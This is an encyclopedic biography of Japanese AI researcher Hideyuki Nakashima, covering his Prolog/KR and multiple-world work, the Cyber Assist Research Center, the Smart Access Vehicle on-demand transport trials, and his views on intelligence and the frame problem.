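# Hideyuki Nakashima: career and views of a Japanese AI researcher and university president

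## Education and research at the Electrotechnical Laboratory

Hideyuki Nakashima (中島秀之), born in Nishinomiya in 1952, is a Japanese artificial intelligence researcher and the president of Sapporo City University. His early work was on programming languages for knowledge representation, which means writing facts and rules in a form that a program can draw conclusions from. He later directed a government research centre that tried to connect digital services to the physical world, and from 2004 he ran a university in Hakodate. According to Sapporo City University's profile of him (*学長プロフィール*), he took up AI because he was interested in how human intelligence works.

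| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| from 1983 | Researcher, Electrotechnical Laboratory (ETL) |
| until 2004 | Director, Cyber Assist Research Center, AIST |
| 2004–2016 | President, Future University Hakodate |
| from 2016 | Project professor, University of Tokyo |
| by 2020 to the present | President, Sapporo City University |

NII's *Nakashima Hideyuki 中島 秀之*, a page in the national database of research grants, first lists him in Sapporo for 2020. The city's magazine, 広報さっぽろ (2026), still named him as president in its September issue.

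The Electrotechnical Laboratory (ETL, 電子技術総合研究所) was the electronics and computing laboratory of Japan's trade and industry ministry. It became part of the larger National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) in a reorganisation. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) is the field's learned society in Japan and scheduled its 40th annual conference for June 2026 in Takasaki (人工知能学会, 2025).

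### Student years

In *AIの歴史概観* ("An overview of the history of AI"), Nakashima (2016) showed a University of Tokyo class a curriculum vitae in which every step from primary school onward comes three years after the one before. He entered the university's science stream in 1971, moved into mathematical engineering in 1974, began a master's course in information engineering in 1977 and a doctoral course in 1980, and finished in 1983. He spent twelve years at university, as he pointed out on the slide, compared with the usual nine for a Japanese doctorate.

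Hidetoshi Shirai, a fellow graduate student who became a professor at Chukyo University (中京大学), described Nakashima's training in a report for the university on a lecture Nakashima gave there in February 2017. Shirai wrote that Nakashima studied computer science under Eiiti Wada, often visited ETL while still a student, and went to MIT on an exchange, where he learned from Carl Hewitt and Marvin Minsky. In his own slides, Nakashima dates the exchange to 1978 and mentions only Hewitt, who had designed an early AI language called Planner. Minsky had proposed that people store knowledge in "frames", bundles of expectations about a familiar kind of thing, with default values that a particular case can override. The first language Nakashima designed was an attempt to merge frames with logic.

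In 1977 Nakashima and some other students started a private AI study group called AIUEO. The name lists the five Japanese vowels in dictionary order and begins with "AI". Nakashima says he was one of four founders and came up with the name, while Shirai counts five founders, including himself. The group also translated AI books into Japanese, including one on expert systems and one on mental models. Two members, Hitoshi Matsubara and Koichi Hori, later became presidents of JSAI. JSAI's journal was only in its second volume in 1987, so AIUEO had no national AI journal to publish in for most of its first decade.

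### Logic programming and Prolog/KR

Nakashima wrote his thesis on Prolog, the best-known language for logic programming. In this style the programmer states facts and rules and leaves the system to search for a proof of a query. A whole program fits in three lines:

```
human(turing).
fallible(X) :- human(X).
?- fallible(Y).
```

The first line states the fact that Turing is human. The second is a rule that X is fallible if X is human. The third is a query for some Y that is fallible. Prolog looks for a statement whose left side matches the query, finds the rule, and replaces the query with a new one, whether some Y is human. The first line gives the answer, Y = turing. When several rules match, Prolog tries them one at a time. If a choice fails, it returns to the most recent choice point and tries the next option, a process called backtracking.

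Prolog was about a decade old when Nakashima finished his doctorate. According to Nakamura and Suzuki's *PROLOGの紹介* ("An introduction to Prolog"), Alain Colmerauer's group in Marseille devised it in 1972 as a system for proving theorems. Robert Kowalski, then at Edinburgh, worked out in 1974 how to interpret it as a programming language, and David Warren and colleagues produced a practical implementation there in 1977.

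Nakashima's version was Prolog/KR, where KR stands for knowledge representation. Its manual, *Prolog/KR Version C-15*, has the same rule about fallible humans, written `(ASSERT (FALLIBLE *X) (HUMAN *X))`. The brackets come from Lisp, the older AI language, and make programs and data the same kind of object. The bigger change is that programmers have more control over the search. Prolog searches whether or not the programmer wants it to, whereas Prolog/KR has commands, such as `IF`, `COND` and `LOOP`, that limit backtracking, so a programmer can make one passage run straight through like Lisp and let the next one search. Standard Prolog has a blunter tool for this, the "cut", which discards the remaining alternatives. Prolog/KR includes the cut for compatibility, with a note that the implementor advises against using it.

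Other additions serve AI programs more directly. A programmer can store facts in an indexed database for quick retrieval and attach a "daemon", a piece of code that runs once when a matching fact is added. In the manual's example, adding the fact that Turing is human triggers a daemon that reports that Turing is fallible. The system also puts special-case rules ahead of general ones as they are added.

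Nakashima (1984) explained the design in *知識表現用言語としてのProlog/KR* ("Prolog/KR as a knowledge representation language"). Frame-based languages have the devices needed to describe concepts but are weak at describing procedures. Prolog is strong on procedures, and predicate logic gives its programs a clear meaning, but it lacks those conceptual devices. So he kept Prolog as the base and added "multiple worlds" to serve the purpose of frames, which let programmers arrange concepts in a hierarchy where lower ones inherit from higher ones. He submitted the paper from the university, and it later won a prize. The same year, he presented the language in *Knowledge representation in Prolog/KR* (1984), a five-page paper at the first International Symposium on Logic Programming.

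Shirai also wrote that the thesis influenced the Fifth Generation Computer project, the trade and industry ministry's large programme to build a new kind of computer for AI. The finished thesis is unlikely to have shaped the project's original plan, because Nakashima did not complete his doctorate until 1983. Kowalski (1982) reported in May 1982 that the project had already chosen logic programming for its core language, and described a diagram of the plan that Koichi Furukawa had shown at a workshop in Sweden that March. It is quite possible that Nakashima's ideas reached the planners before the thesis did, since he was visiting ETL, a laboratory of the same ministry, as a student, or that they affected work inside the project once it was running. Furukawa later co-edited a conference volume that includes a paper by Nakashima, so the two men moved in the same circle. However, none of this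 is independent evidence of influence, and so far Shirai is the only source for the claim. The project's own language, KL1, also eventually dropped Prolog's automatic search, which Prolog/KR kept as its default.

### Uranus and its worlds

By January 1985 Nakashima was at ETL and had a successor language, Uranus. He presented it at a programming symposium in *超時空プログラミングシステムUranus* (roughly, "Uranus, a programming system beyond space and time") (Nakashima, 1985). The entry *Uranus* in FOLDOC, an online dictionary of computing, describes the language as an extension of Prolog written in Common Lisp, with the multiple-world mechanism and a notation for functional programming, in which a program computes by evaluating expressions.

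The mechanism dates from Prolog/KR, and its rules are in the Prolog/KR manual. A world is a named collection of definitions. Every user starts with one world for the system's built-in predicates and another, `STANDARD-WORLD`, for the user's own. `CREATE-WORLD` makes a new world. To use it, the programmer writes `WITH`, the world's name, and the goals to prove inside it. Worlds can nest. An inner world inherits the definitions of the worlds around it, but its own definition of a predicate overrides theirs while it is open. Definitions in a world that isn't open have no effect.

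The stock example in this field is that birds fly and penguins do not. In the notation of the manual it takes two worlds:

```
(CREATE-WORLD BIRD    (FLY ((*X))) (LAYS-EGGS ((*X))))
(CREATE-WORLD PENGUIN (FLY ((*X) (FAIL))))

(WITH BIRD (FLY PINGU))                        succeeds
(WITH BIRD (WITH PENGUIN (FLY PINGU)))         fails
(WITH BIRD (WITH PENGUIN (LAYS-EGGS PINGU)))   succeeds
```

In the `BIRD` world, everything flies and lays eggs. The `PENGUIN` world has one definition, which makes every attempt to prove flight fail. Suppose the program has only the fact that Pingu is a bird. It opens `BIRD` and concludes that Pingu flies. When the fact that Pingu is a penguin is added, the program opens `PENGUIN` inside `BIRD`. It now reaches the penguin definition first, so the proof that Pingu flies fails, even though nobody has edited the rule about birds or added a list of exceptions to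 it. `PENGUIN` has no definition for laying eggs, so the program falls back on `BIRD` and concludes that Pingu lays them.

By contrast, when all the rules sit in one place, a negative rule can stop a search too early. A footnote in the manual gives the example of a small database in which penguins cannot fly and hawks can. The query "can a penguin fly?" correctly fails. But the query "what can fly?" also fails, because the search matches the unknown animal with the penguin, runs into the negative rule, and stops before it gets to the hawk. Putting a quotation mark before the word `PENGUIN` fixes this by preventing it from matching a variable, but the programmer has to foresee how somebody will later phrase a question.

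In *Commonsense Reasoning with the Multiple World Mechanism*, Nakashima (1987) defined common-sense reasoning as reasoning with rules that have exceptions, and said its results "must fit our intuition". He argued that meeting this criterion requires an ordering among the rules, which worlds supply naturally. He called non-monotonic logic, the main rival approach, too weak for the purpose.

Some background is needed to see why. Ordinary logic is monotonic: if premises Γ prove a conclusion φ, then Γ plus any further premises still prove φ. New information can never take a conclusion away, which is no good for penguins. Non-monotonic logics drop this property. A common method is to assume that things are normal unless the facts force one to think otherwise, writing "ab" for abnormal:

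```
bird(x) and not ab1(x)     →  flies(x)
penguin(x) and not ab2(x)  →  not flies(x)
penguin(x)                 →  bird(x)
penguin(pingu)
```

Pingu must be either an abnormal bird that stays on the ground or an abnormal penguin that flies. Each reading contains exactly one abnormality, so minimizing abnormality does not favor either, and the logic does not settle whether he flies. People immediately conclude that he stays on the ground, because the rule about penguins is more specific. Nesting `PENGUIN` inside `BIRD` builds in that preference.

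So the complaint is fair against the plain form of these logics, but less fair against versions with explicit priorities among the rules, since those have an ordering too. Nakashima also worked on the rival approach. NII lists him as a co-researcher on a 1986–1987 project on learning concepts with non-monotonic logic, led by Hiroshi Nakagawa of Yokohama National University.

The mechanism's weakness is that it relies on the programmer to order the worlds correctly. According to the manual, inheritance is dynamic, so a world has no fixed parent and inherits from whatever is open around it. This flexibility lets the same world inherit from different ones at different times, but it also means that nothing in the two definitions above records that penguins are a kind of bird. If the programmer opens the worlds in the wrong order, with `BIRD` inside `PENGUIN`, the program will derive that Pingu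 flies.

In some cases, no ordering of the worlds is right. For example, if Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican, fits two conflicting rules, and neither group is a special case of the other. Non-monotonic logic leaves open whether he was a pacifist, which seems sensible given that information, whereas the worlds mechanism returns whichever conclusion the programmer put innermost. The mechanism also has trouble with questions that involve several worlds. To find out which of many animals can fly, a program has to open the right world for each of them in turn. Programmers also have to think of exceptions beforehand. The program will conclude that a robin with a broken wing can fly unless someone has written a world for injured birds, and the same applies to caged birds and birds in oil slicks. This is related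 to the frame problem, the difficulty that no reasoner can list or check everything that might matter.

Nakashima used the device to represent sequences in time as well as concepts. One can treat each moment as a world inside the previous one. If a robot moves a cup from the table to the shelf, the new world only has to record the cup's new position, and it inherits the rest of the room from the previous world. Sapporo City University's profile of Nakashima lists a prize-winning paper of his on time and problem solving with multiple worlds.

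Other researchers also used the mechanism. In the clearest example, *Program Transformation on the Multiple World Mechanism*, Nakagawa and Itoh (1987) applied to it techniques for rewriting one program into another, hoping to join two branches of AI research that had developed separately. Nakagawa shares his name and field with the leader of the non-monotonic logic project, so the paper is better evidence of a group working with Nakashima than of a wide following.

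### Belief, situations and agents

In June 1987 Nakashima applied worlds to the study of language. *Manipulation of Embedded Context Using the Multiple World Mechanism* (Kurata and Nakashima, 1987) dealt with verbs such as "think" and "believe". A sentence that follows one of these verbs changes its meaning when it is taken out of that context. For example, if Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly, it does not follow that she believes Clark Kent can fly, even though Clark Kent is Superman. Kurata and Nakashima used worlds to implement reasoning inside such a context, and they noted that some verbs allow particular inferences there.

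A world is a natural way to represent Lois's beliefs, since it can hold claims that are false outside it. According to the Prolog/KR manual, an inner world inherits everything from the outer one that it does not override. This works well for the ordinary knowledge that Lois shares with everybody else, but it also includes the fact that Clark Kent is Superman, unless the programmer blocks it.

Kurata and Nakashima cite *Situations and Attitudes* (1983), in which Jon Barwise and John Perry argued that the meaning of a sentence depends on the limited situation in which somebody utters it. Work on the theory was centred at Stanford's Center for the Study of Language and Information (CSLI). Shirai reports that Nakashima, while at ETL, took part in research links with CSLI and with nearby SRI (originally the Stanford Research Institute). He does not give dates or name projects, so it is hard to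 say how much of Nakashima's thinking came from Stanford. Nakashima was still interested in the subject nearly thirty years later, when he lectured on the problems of symbol processing and dependence on situation in *記号処理の諸問題と状況依存性* (Nakashima 2016). From 2020 to 2024 he was a co-researcher on a linguistics project that tried to explain words like "may" and "must" without the notion of possible worlds.

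In the 1990s his research at ETL turned to agents, programs that act with some independence and interact with one another. The record of this work is thinner and consists mostly of titles. Sapporo City University's profile lists a paper that won a prize in January 1993, on a model of conversation between agents "towards a cooperative architecture", and a 1997 award from ETL for research on cooperative architecture. The paper's title suggests a system in which separate programs coordinate by talking to each other. That would be closely related to his work on belief, because an agent that talks to another has to keep track of what the other believes. The profile also lists a computer model of how people acquire language, using a general learning mechanism, which won a cognitive science prize in 1993. In 2000 Nakashima combined logic and agents in a textbook, 知的エージェントのための集合と論理 ("Sets and logic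 for intelligent agents").

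## The Cyber Assist Research Center and the university posts

When the trade and industry ministry merged its laboratories into AIST in April 2001, Nakashima became the first director of AIST's new Cyber Assist Research Center. In his work on language, he had treated a speaker's situation as part of a sentence's meaning. At the centre he applied the same idea to everyday devices, which would need far fewer instructions if they could take into account where the user was and what was happening there.

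The centre was what remained of a larger plan, roughly its software part. In 1998 a study group led by Yuichiro Anzai, later president of Keio University, proposed rebuilding Japan's social infrastructure around information technology. The ministry used such studies to prepare national projects like the Fifth Generation programme, but it never launched this one, partly because the plan cut across several ministries.

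### Grounding the digital world

Nakashima, Nishimura and Hasida, in *Cyber Assist for Situated Human Support* (2002), defined "cyber" as "digital + real". They wanted to ground digital information in physical places, things and people. Their examples included a museum guide that describes whatever the visitor is standing in front of, and a shopping cart that exchanges data with the shelves so that the shopper can skip the checkout.

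The usual slogan for mobile computing at the time was "anytime, anywhere, anyone", but Nakashima preferred "here, now and me". A phone that can fetch every train timetable in Japan satisfies the first slogan, but to satisfy the second it has to show the next train from the user's platform to their next appointment.

Words such as "here" and "now" also have no fixed meaning without a place and a time. The centre planned to get these from the user's location and match them with "intelligent content", documents with tags that describe their meaning in a form a program can use. If a visitor asks what there is to eat near here, the location determines what "here" means and the tags identify the restaurants.

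In 2007 Nakashima gave an invited talk on the project at IJCAI, the main international AI conference, according to Sapporo City University's profile of him. By then he was arguing that designers should arrange a system's setting so that the right response follows, without the system having to sense the situation, build a description of it and compute a response. The ticket gates at Japanese stations are an example. The passage admits one person at a time and the card works only within about 10 centimetres, so the gate charges the right traveller without calculating who is standing where. If the card worked from five metres away, the gate would need some other way to identify the person to charge.

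### The devices and their privacy

The centre's ideal device was My-Button, a portable terminal with one button and no screen or keyboard. It would learn its owner's habits over time, so that a single press at the right moment brought the right service. Nakashima compared this to an old couple who anticipate each other's wishes. He kept the button because he thought the user should make the final decision.

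The first usable version was CoBIT, a small earpiece terminal without a battery. A lamp sends out an infrared beam that carries both the sound and the power to play it, so the user hears the message only when standing in the beam and facing the lamp. A reflective sheet on the terminal lets cameras find it. Direction matters in some uses, such as at a crossing, where a blind pedestrian needs the signal for the road ahead and not the one for the road to the side. The centre turned to CoBIT after trying a more ambitious laser device that could measure positions in three dimensions but cost about ten million yen per set.

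Privacy was one of the project's two main targets. A phone call goes to a unique number, which can identify the phone's owner. The centre proposed sending messages to a place instead, where any device present would receive them. It also planned to split each user's history between the device and the servers around it, so that the servers' part would be unreadable without the device. Nakashima and colleagues wrote that a server would have "no clue" to the owner's identity.

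That was too strong, because a record of places can identify somebody without a name or number. Very few people share both a home address and a workplace. The splitting scheme also had a gap, which the researchers recognised but never solved. A doctor who opens a patient's record while the patient is present can copy it from the screen and keep it. Some of the systems they built tracked people by design. Their conference badges sent out an ID so that the organisers could keep a record of visitors, and ceiling sensors at the 2005 Aichi Expo, a world's fair, followed the ID tags in visitors' terminals. An ID on a borrowed terminal need not lead to a name, but this was still far from communication without IDs.

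### "Ten years too early"

The centre tested its devices outside the laboratory early and found problems that laboratory tests had missed. At several exhibitions the infrared lamps burned out long before their rated life ended. The team traced the fault to voltage peaks in the sound signal and redesigned the circuit. For the Expo it planned commentary in five languages but had enough bandwidth for only two. In Yokohama it tested a room where a resident could say "I want to watch NHK news" and the system would turn on the television, find the channel and close the curtains if the room was too bright. One blind participant said he telephoned friends to ask what was happening on screen, so the researchers added a way to keep televisions in different homes on the same channel.

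None of this became a product in its own right. In 2003 the centre's researchers started a company, Cyber Assist One, because no manufacturer would make and install their devices. AIST then barred the company from bidding for the centre's work because some of the staff were also shareholders and directors. The ban removed most of the reason for having the company.

The centre merged into a larger AIST institute in July 2004, according to its own chronology, although Nakashima has also said it ended midway through the Expo the following year. He left for Hakodate in 2004, and his deputy, Koiti Hasida, succeeded him.

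According to Shirai, Nakashima said in his 2017 lecture that the project had come ten years too early. He said a new technology needs about a decade to win acceptance and the centre had only three years. He also blamed the name, because people took "cyber" to mean the internet, which was nearly the opposite of what he intended.

Timing can't be the whole explanation. Suica, the ticket card that works at those station gates, entered service in November 2001, when the centre was seven months old, and it relied on physical position as Nakashima recommended. But the railway company behind Suica owned the gates, whereas CoBIT was useless until somebody installed lamps. Nakashima was early in expecting services to depend on location. Phones with satellite positioning later brought such services to most people, and he had already acknowledged in his 2002 paper that they could do a similar job. Phones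 work through numbers and accounts, so the services arrived without the anonymity he had wanted to build in.

### President in Hakodate

In 1994 Hakodate, a port city in southern Hokkaido, gave up trying to attract a national university and decided to create a local one. Future University Hakodate opened in April 2000, according to the university's report on its 2014–2019 plan. It belongs to a union of the city and two neighbouring municipalities and has one faculty, Systems Information Science.

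Nakashima became president of Future University Hakodate in 2004. In a 2007 interview by Ibaraki, *Professor Hideyuki Nakashima, President Future University, Internationally Renowned Computer Scientist and Visionary*, he said he had divided his life into two halves of 50 years, one for learning and one for passing on what he had learned. He was 50 when he received the invitation from Hakodate.

Ibaraki introduced him as the youngest professor in Japanese history to be offered a university presidency. The claim is wrong as stated, since the mathematician Dairoku Kikuchi became president of Tokyo Imperial University in 1898, at 43.

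The faculty then had two departments, Complex Systems and Media Architecture. Nakashima told Ibaraki that the Complex Systems department was the only one of its kind in Japan and served as the university's "sign board", but that its subject was hard to use in design. People define a complex system negatively, as one that nobody can understand by dividing it into simpler parts, and this definition is of little use to an engineer. He had therefore asked the two departments to come up with joint research topics.

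In April 2010 the university reorganised them into a department of Information Architecture and a department of Complex and Intelligent Systems. The second name combines complexity and intelligence, which fits what Nakashima had asked for, though his request may not have caused the change. His own research moved in the same direction. NII lists a grant he led from 2011 to 2014 on cellular automata, grids of cells that each change according to simple rules about their neighbours. He and his colleagues wanted to design a system in which patterns emerge on several levels, each from the one below.

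The biggest legal change came in April 2008, when the university became a public university corporation, a separate body with its own board. By his last term Nakashima was both president and chair of the board. The university also opened a Tokyo office in 2005, turned its joint research centre into a broader centre for work with the community in 2012, and added a centre for information systems design in 2015. It stayed small, with about 1,070 undergraduates and fewer than 90 graduate students in his last two years. An evaluation committee appointed by the municipal union gave it the second-highest of four grades in all eleven areas for both years. These grades are respectable, but they reflect how well the university kept to its plans more than Nakashima's influence.

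### The Smart Access Vehicle

The clearest product of his presidency is a transport system that grew out of work at AIST. According to the Ministry of the Environment, its technology goes back to simulations of on-demand buses that AIST began in 2001. Cyber Assist researchers were among those working on the simulations.

*IT が可能にする新しい社会サービスのデザイン* ("Designing new social services that IT makes possible") is Nakashima's final report on a project that ran from October 2012 to September 2015. It starts with a problem in Japan's regional cities. As more people drive, bus companies lose passengers and cut services, which makes even more passengers leave. Meanwhile, more old people are giving up their licences and need the buses. Nakashima proposed replacing every bus and taxi in a city with vehicles that have no fixed routes or timetables and are controlled by one computer system. He called this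 the Smart Access Vehicle.

A ride works as follows:

1. The passenger marks a pick-up point and a destination on a phone map, and can add a deadline for arrival.
2. For each vehicle, the program tries inserting the two new stops at every possible position in the list of stops the vehicle already has. If there are four stops on the list, there are 15 ways to do it.
3. For each way, it adds the time until the new passenger arrives to the total delay at the existing stops. It throws out any option that would break somebody's deadline. The lowest total is that vehicle's bid.
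4. The vehicle with the lowest bid gets the passenger, whose phone shows its number and the expected times. The driver's screen shows the new order of stops.
5. Other passengers can join along the way by the same procedure.

Suppose one van could deliver a new passenger in 15 minutes, but the detour would make each of its two remaining stops four minutes late. Its bid is 15 + 8 = 23. An empty van further away needs 20 minutes and delays nobody, so it bids 20 and wins, even though the new passenger arrives five minutes later.

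The program never reassigns a passenger to another vehicle or reorders existing stops. This keeps the calculation small enough to run in real time, but it sometimes misses a better arrangement. The program rejects a request if no vehicle can meet the deadline or if walking would be quicker. The Hakodate version used a table of travel times calculated for empty roads, which is an optimistic assumption in a city.

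### Trials and simulations

| Trial | Vehicles | Riders | Rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hakodate, October 2013, 6 days | 5 | 38 | 1,020 |
| Hakodate, 27 April 2014 | 16 | 34 | 58 |
| Hakodate, 30 May to 2 June 2015 | 20 (on 1 June) | 211 | 523 |
| Nagoya, February to March 2018 | 30 | 89 | 456 |
| Ota, November 2018 to January 2019 | 38 | 14 | 111 |

The Hakodate figures come from the detailed results in Nakashima's report. The report's summary gives different figures, including 30 vehicles and 500 passengers for 2015. The total of 1,020 rides in 2013 also seems odd because it works out to about 27 per passenger in six days. Either the volunteers rode very often or the number is a misprint.

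In 2014 and 2015 the passengers were people attending academic conferences, and the 2015 conference was JSAI's own. Nakashima, Koshiba and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had previously dispatched several fully on-demand shared vehicles automatically in real time. The tests also showed that passengers who noticed a mistake after sending a request in the phone app could not cancel it. *Ambient Intelligence View of User-Interface Design for Smart Access Vehicles* (Nakashima, Hirata and Sano, 2015) described revisions to the interface and connected its future design to ambient intelligence, a common European name for the kind of computing that Cyber Assist had pursued.

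The Hakodate trials tested whether the system would run and whether people could use it. They were not a test of efficiency, and for that Nakashima's team relied on simulation. One simulation scored convenience by the share of walking time that a passenger saves:

convenience = average of 1 − (waiting time + riding time) / walking time

A trip with a ten-minute wait and a ten-minute ride scores 0.75 if walking would take 80 minutes. In the simulation of central Hakodate, the score stopped improving at about 50 vehicles, and having three or eight seats per vehicle made no visible difference. The simulation left out other traffic and traffic lights.

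Another set of simulations replaced some or all of the city's 890 daily bus runs with on-demand ones while keeping the total number of runs the same. With few passengers, more on-demand service meant shorter journeys on average. At 10,000 trips a day the best mix was about 60% on-demand, and at 30,000 the switch hardly helped because the vehicles spent so much time on detours. The team estimated actual demand at 2,326 trips a day, a level at which replacing more of the buses helped. The simulations therefore support the proposal for a city with Hakodate's demand, but they are evidence against the idea that flexible routes are always better, because a busy fixed route already groups passengers efficiently.

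*Platform for full-automatic realtime demand-responsive mobility system SAVS* (Hirata, Nakashima and colleagues, 2019) reports a paid trial of the system in Nagoya. Passengers paid a fixed fare equal to a normal taxi fare, or 60% of that if somebody else shared the ride. Of the 273 people who registered, 89 used the system. With about 21 rides a day in an area 12 kilometres across, two passengers can't often have been going the same way at the same time, so the trial was a better test of fares and booking than of sharing.

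In Ota, a city in Gunma Prefecture, the researchers offered empty seats in a day-care centre's vans to its users on days they did not attend. Fourteen people together took just over one ride a day. Hirata and colleagues blamed law, administration, vested interests and habit for Japan's slow progress with this kind of transport. Those obstacles are real (the Nagoya fares needed official approval), but the low ridership in Ota suggests that finding passengers was also a problem.

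### Mirai Share

Nakashima and his colleagues founded the company Mirai Share to sell the system in July 2016, a few months after his presidency ended. Mirai Share (2025) lists Nakashima and Hitoshi Matsubara, his old colleague from the AIUEO study group, under the heading of chairman. Wataru Matsudate, a director of the software company atWare, runs Mirai Share as representative director. The company provides routing and dispatching for taxi, bus and shuttle operators and advises them on whether to adopt the system.

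Mirai Share began with better backing than Cyber Assist One. Its main shareholders are atWare, North Pacific Bank and the travel company JTB. The Ministry of the Environment reported that it took part in a 2017 trial of shared taxis for tourists in Sakaiminato and a 2018 trial in Yokohama with the phone company NTT Docomo. It was still tiny in 2021, with capital of 92 million yen and six employees, according to *はばたく中小企業・小規模事業者300社／商店街30選* (2021), the industry ministry's selection of 300 promising small firms. Unlike Cyber Assist One, which was mostly a workaround, Mirai Share is a real business, but it is far from running all of a city's buses and taxis.

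### Tokyo and Sapporo

After Hakodate, Nakashima held a post at the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Information Science and Technology, in an advanced AI education programme endowed by outside donors. Shirai reported in 2017 that he was teaching and researching what he called anticipatory intelligence, AI that would draw on brain science and act on its predictions.

By 2019 he was at Sapporo City University, the affiliation Hirata and colleagues gave for him. He is its president and chairs its board. The university teaches design and nursing, which makes it an unusual place for an AI researcher. Nakashima has tried to bring AI, design and nursing together, largely by working on how to get people from one place to another, as he had in Hakodate.

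The main example is a grant he led from the 2022 to the 2025 financial year, on using AI and "positive health" to encourage social ties among older people. Positive health treats health as the ability to adapt and manage one's own life, rather than only the absence of disease. NII lists nursing, cold regions, help with going out and on-demand transport among the project's keywords. In Sapporo, snow can keep old people indoors for much of the winter, so they see fewer people. A shared vehicle might help with that in a way that a medical appointment at home would not.

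The team presented its work on "nursing MaaS" at Momijidai, a housing estate in Sapporo, in 2022. MaaS, or mobility as a service, lets people order transport as they need it instead of owning a car. Another talk that year covered a social experiment that applied the same approach to home-visit rehabilitation. NII lists one other presentation for the grant, also from 2022, and no journal article with results. The idea is plausible and the team did some early fieldwork, but the NII listing includes no published evidence that older people ended up with more company.

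## His views on intelligence and on AI in society

In February 2017, Nakashima lectured on the past and future of AI research at Chukyo University in Nagoya. Shirai's report of the lecture covers Nakashima's ideas about intelligence and his hopes for society. It is a sympathetic listener's summary, but Nakashima's slides for the Tokyo class he taught the previous September cover many of the same topics and agree with the report on the main points.

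### Acting on too little information

Nakashima defines intelligence as the ability to deal appropriately with a situation when information is missing. He explained the definition in *身体性の無い知を考える* ("Disembodied Intelligence – Is It Possible?"), a 2013 paper for JSAI's annual conference. Sorting a list takes no intelligence in his sense, because an algorithm always reaches the right answer. Playing Go does, because the players can see the whole board but lack the time and memory to work through every continuation. They rely instead on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work but sometimes fail.

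This distinction is hard to maintain. Nakashima classes finding the quickest tour of several cities as a problem that needs no intelligence. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10^16 possible round trips, and a computer that checks a billion a second would need almost two years to check them all. With 25 cities it would need nearly ten million years. Better algorithms exist, but they also take too long on large enough problems, and then the tour is in the same position as Go. Nakashima partly admits this in a footnote, where he says that nobody can distinguish in principle between a shortage of information and a shortage of computing power. So whether a problem calls for intelligence depends partly on the resources of whoever faces it. This fits his view that intelligence is a matter of degree and that even bacteria have some.

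He uses the same distinction to separate AI from the rest of information technology. AI handles problems that nobody yet has an algorithm for, and once a method works well enough to use, people stop calling it AI. His examples are machines that read postal codes, face recognition in cameras and the search for cheap flights. Takao Terano, another Japanese AI researcher, made much the same point in *人工知能研究の過去・現在・未来* ("The past, present and future of AI research", 2019).

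It described the field's first decades well but fits the present poorly. Chatbots are in everyday use, and people still call them AI. Nakashima also wrote in 2019 that AI had recently come into practical use for the first time in history, which is hard to reconcile with the postal code example. He could reply that chatbots still guess and make mistakes, so they count as AI under his distinction.

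### The robot and the bomb

The frame problem is Nakashima's main reason for thinking that a reasoner cannot rely on internal reasoning alone. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised it in 1969, as the philosopher 羽地亮 recounts in *「フレーム問題」の解消* ("Dissolving the frame problem"). In its original form, the problem is that a program that reasons in logic must represent both what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged. With 1,000 facts and 100 actions, there are 100,000 combinations to cover, and in nearly all of them the action does not change the fact.

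The wider version is about relevance. In a 1984 story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a robot has to fetch its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. It pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. It spends its time proving irrelevant ones, such as that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and the bomb goes off before it acts. A third robot is built to ignore irrelevant consequences, but it is still listing the ones to ignore when the bomb goes off. Nakashima told a version in Nagoya in which the robot has to rescue a work of art.

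He gives a gentler example in *複雑系情報処理としてのAI研究とその方法論* (2019), an article on AI and complex systems for the Physical Society of Japan. It comes from a short story by Motoko Arai in which someone has to teach a tidying robot what counts as rubbish. An old document and a receipt needed for the accounts are both scraps of paper, and telling them apart takes knowledge of the owner's whole life.

Nakashima thinks that people, like machines, cannot solve the frame problem, but that they act in ways that keep it from coming up. 羽地亮 disagrees and calls it a pseudo-problem when applied to people. Their views are similar in that neither believes people run through a list of everything that might matter. But Nakashima wants to build a machine, so he still needs to know how people manage without such a list.

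### Letting the environment compute

Nakashima argues that people and animals let the environment do part of the computing. He illustrates this with a climber on a slope of loose rock, an example he took from a television programme about mountaineering. The climber can't tell by looking whether a stone will hold, so he puts a foot on it lightly, feels whether it moves, and only then steps up. A classical AI system would instead try to infer the answer from a camera image.

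Animals economise in the same way. A newly hatched greylag goose follows the first moving thing it sees. Its genes need to carry only that rule, not a description of a mother goose, and the rule keeps working even if geese change shape over many generations. But it fails in unusual surroundings, as when goslings followed Konrad Lorenz, who discovered the effect.

Nakashima connects this to the robots of Rodney Brooks, which ran several fast loops between sensing and acting in parallel. The lowest loop can dodge an obstacle by reflex, without waiting for the robot to recognise it. iRobot's vacuum cleaners use this design. Nakashima extends the idea by counting the environment as part of the system, so that a robot may disturb the world to learn from it. In *主体と環世界* ("Embodiment of an Agent as the Umwelt", 2012) he even denied that there is any boundary between an agent and its environment.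 The ticket gates he admired in his Cyber Assist years work on a similar principle.

The approach is limited because, when mistakes are serious or irreversible, an agent has to expect the right outcome before it acts. A climber can easily test a stone and take the foot back, but the robot with the bomb in Dennett's story can't learn much by pulling the wagon to see what happens.

### Anticipatory intelligence

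In Tokyo, Nakashima took up work on anticipatory intelligence (予期知能), which deals with expectation. According to Shirai, Nakashima wanted the work to reflect a "Japanese" philosophy as well as brain science. The system would recognise its surroundings and choose an action to suit them.

Deep learning, the method behind the current AI boom, mostly works from the bottom up, from pixels to a label. According to the slides, Nakashima believes that human perception works mainly from the top down. The brain predicts what it is about to see, and the input mostly triggers or corrects that prediction. When skiers put on tinted goggles, the snow looks tinted for a moment and then white again, because they know that snow is white. He wanted to combine the two directions in one system, taking hints from the six layers of the cerebral cortex.

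He hoped this would fix a known weakness of neural networks. A small pattern that people would ignore can make a network misread a picture completely, and a system with firm expectations might reject the absurd reading. This is plausible, but expectations also cause mistakes, such as when people overlook errors in their own writing. NII's list of his presentations includes a 2023 talk titled "Towards anticipatory intelligence", so he evidently still regarded the work as unfinished.

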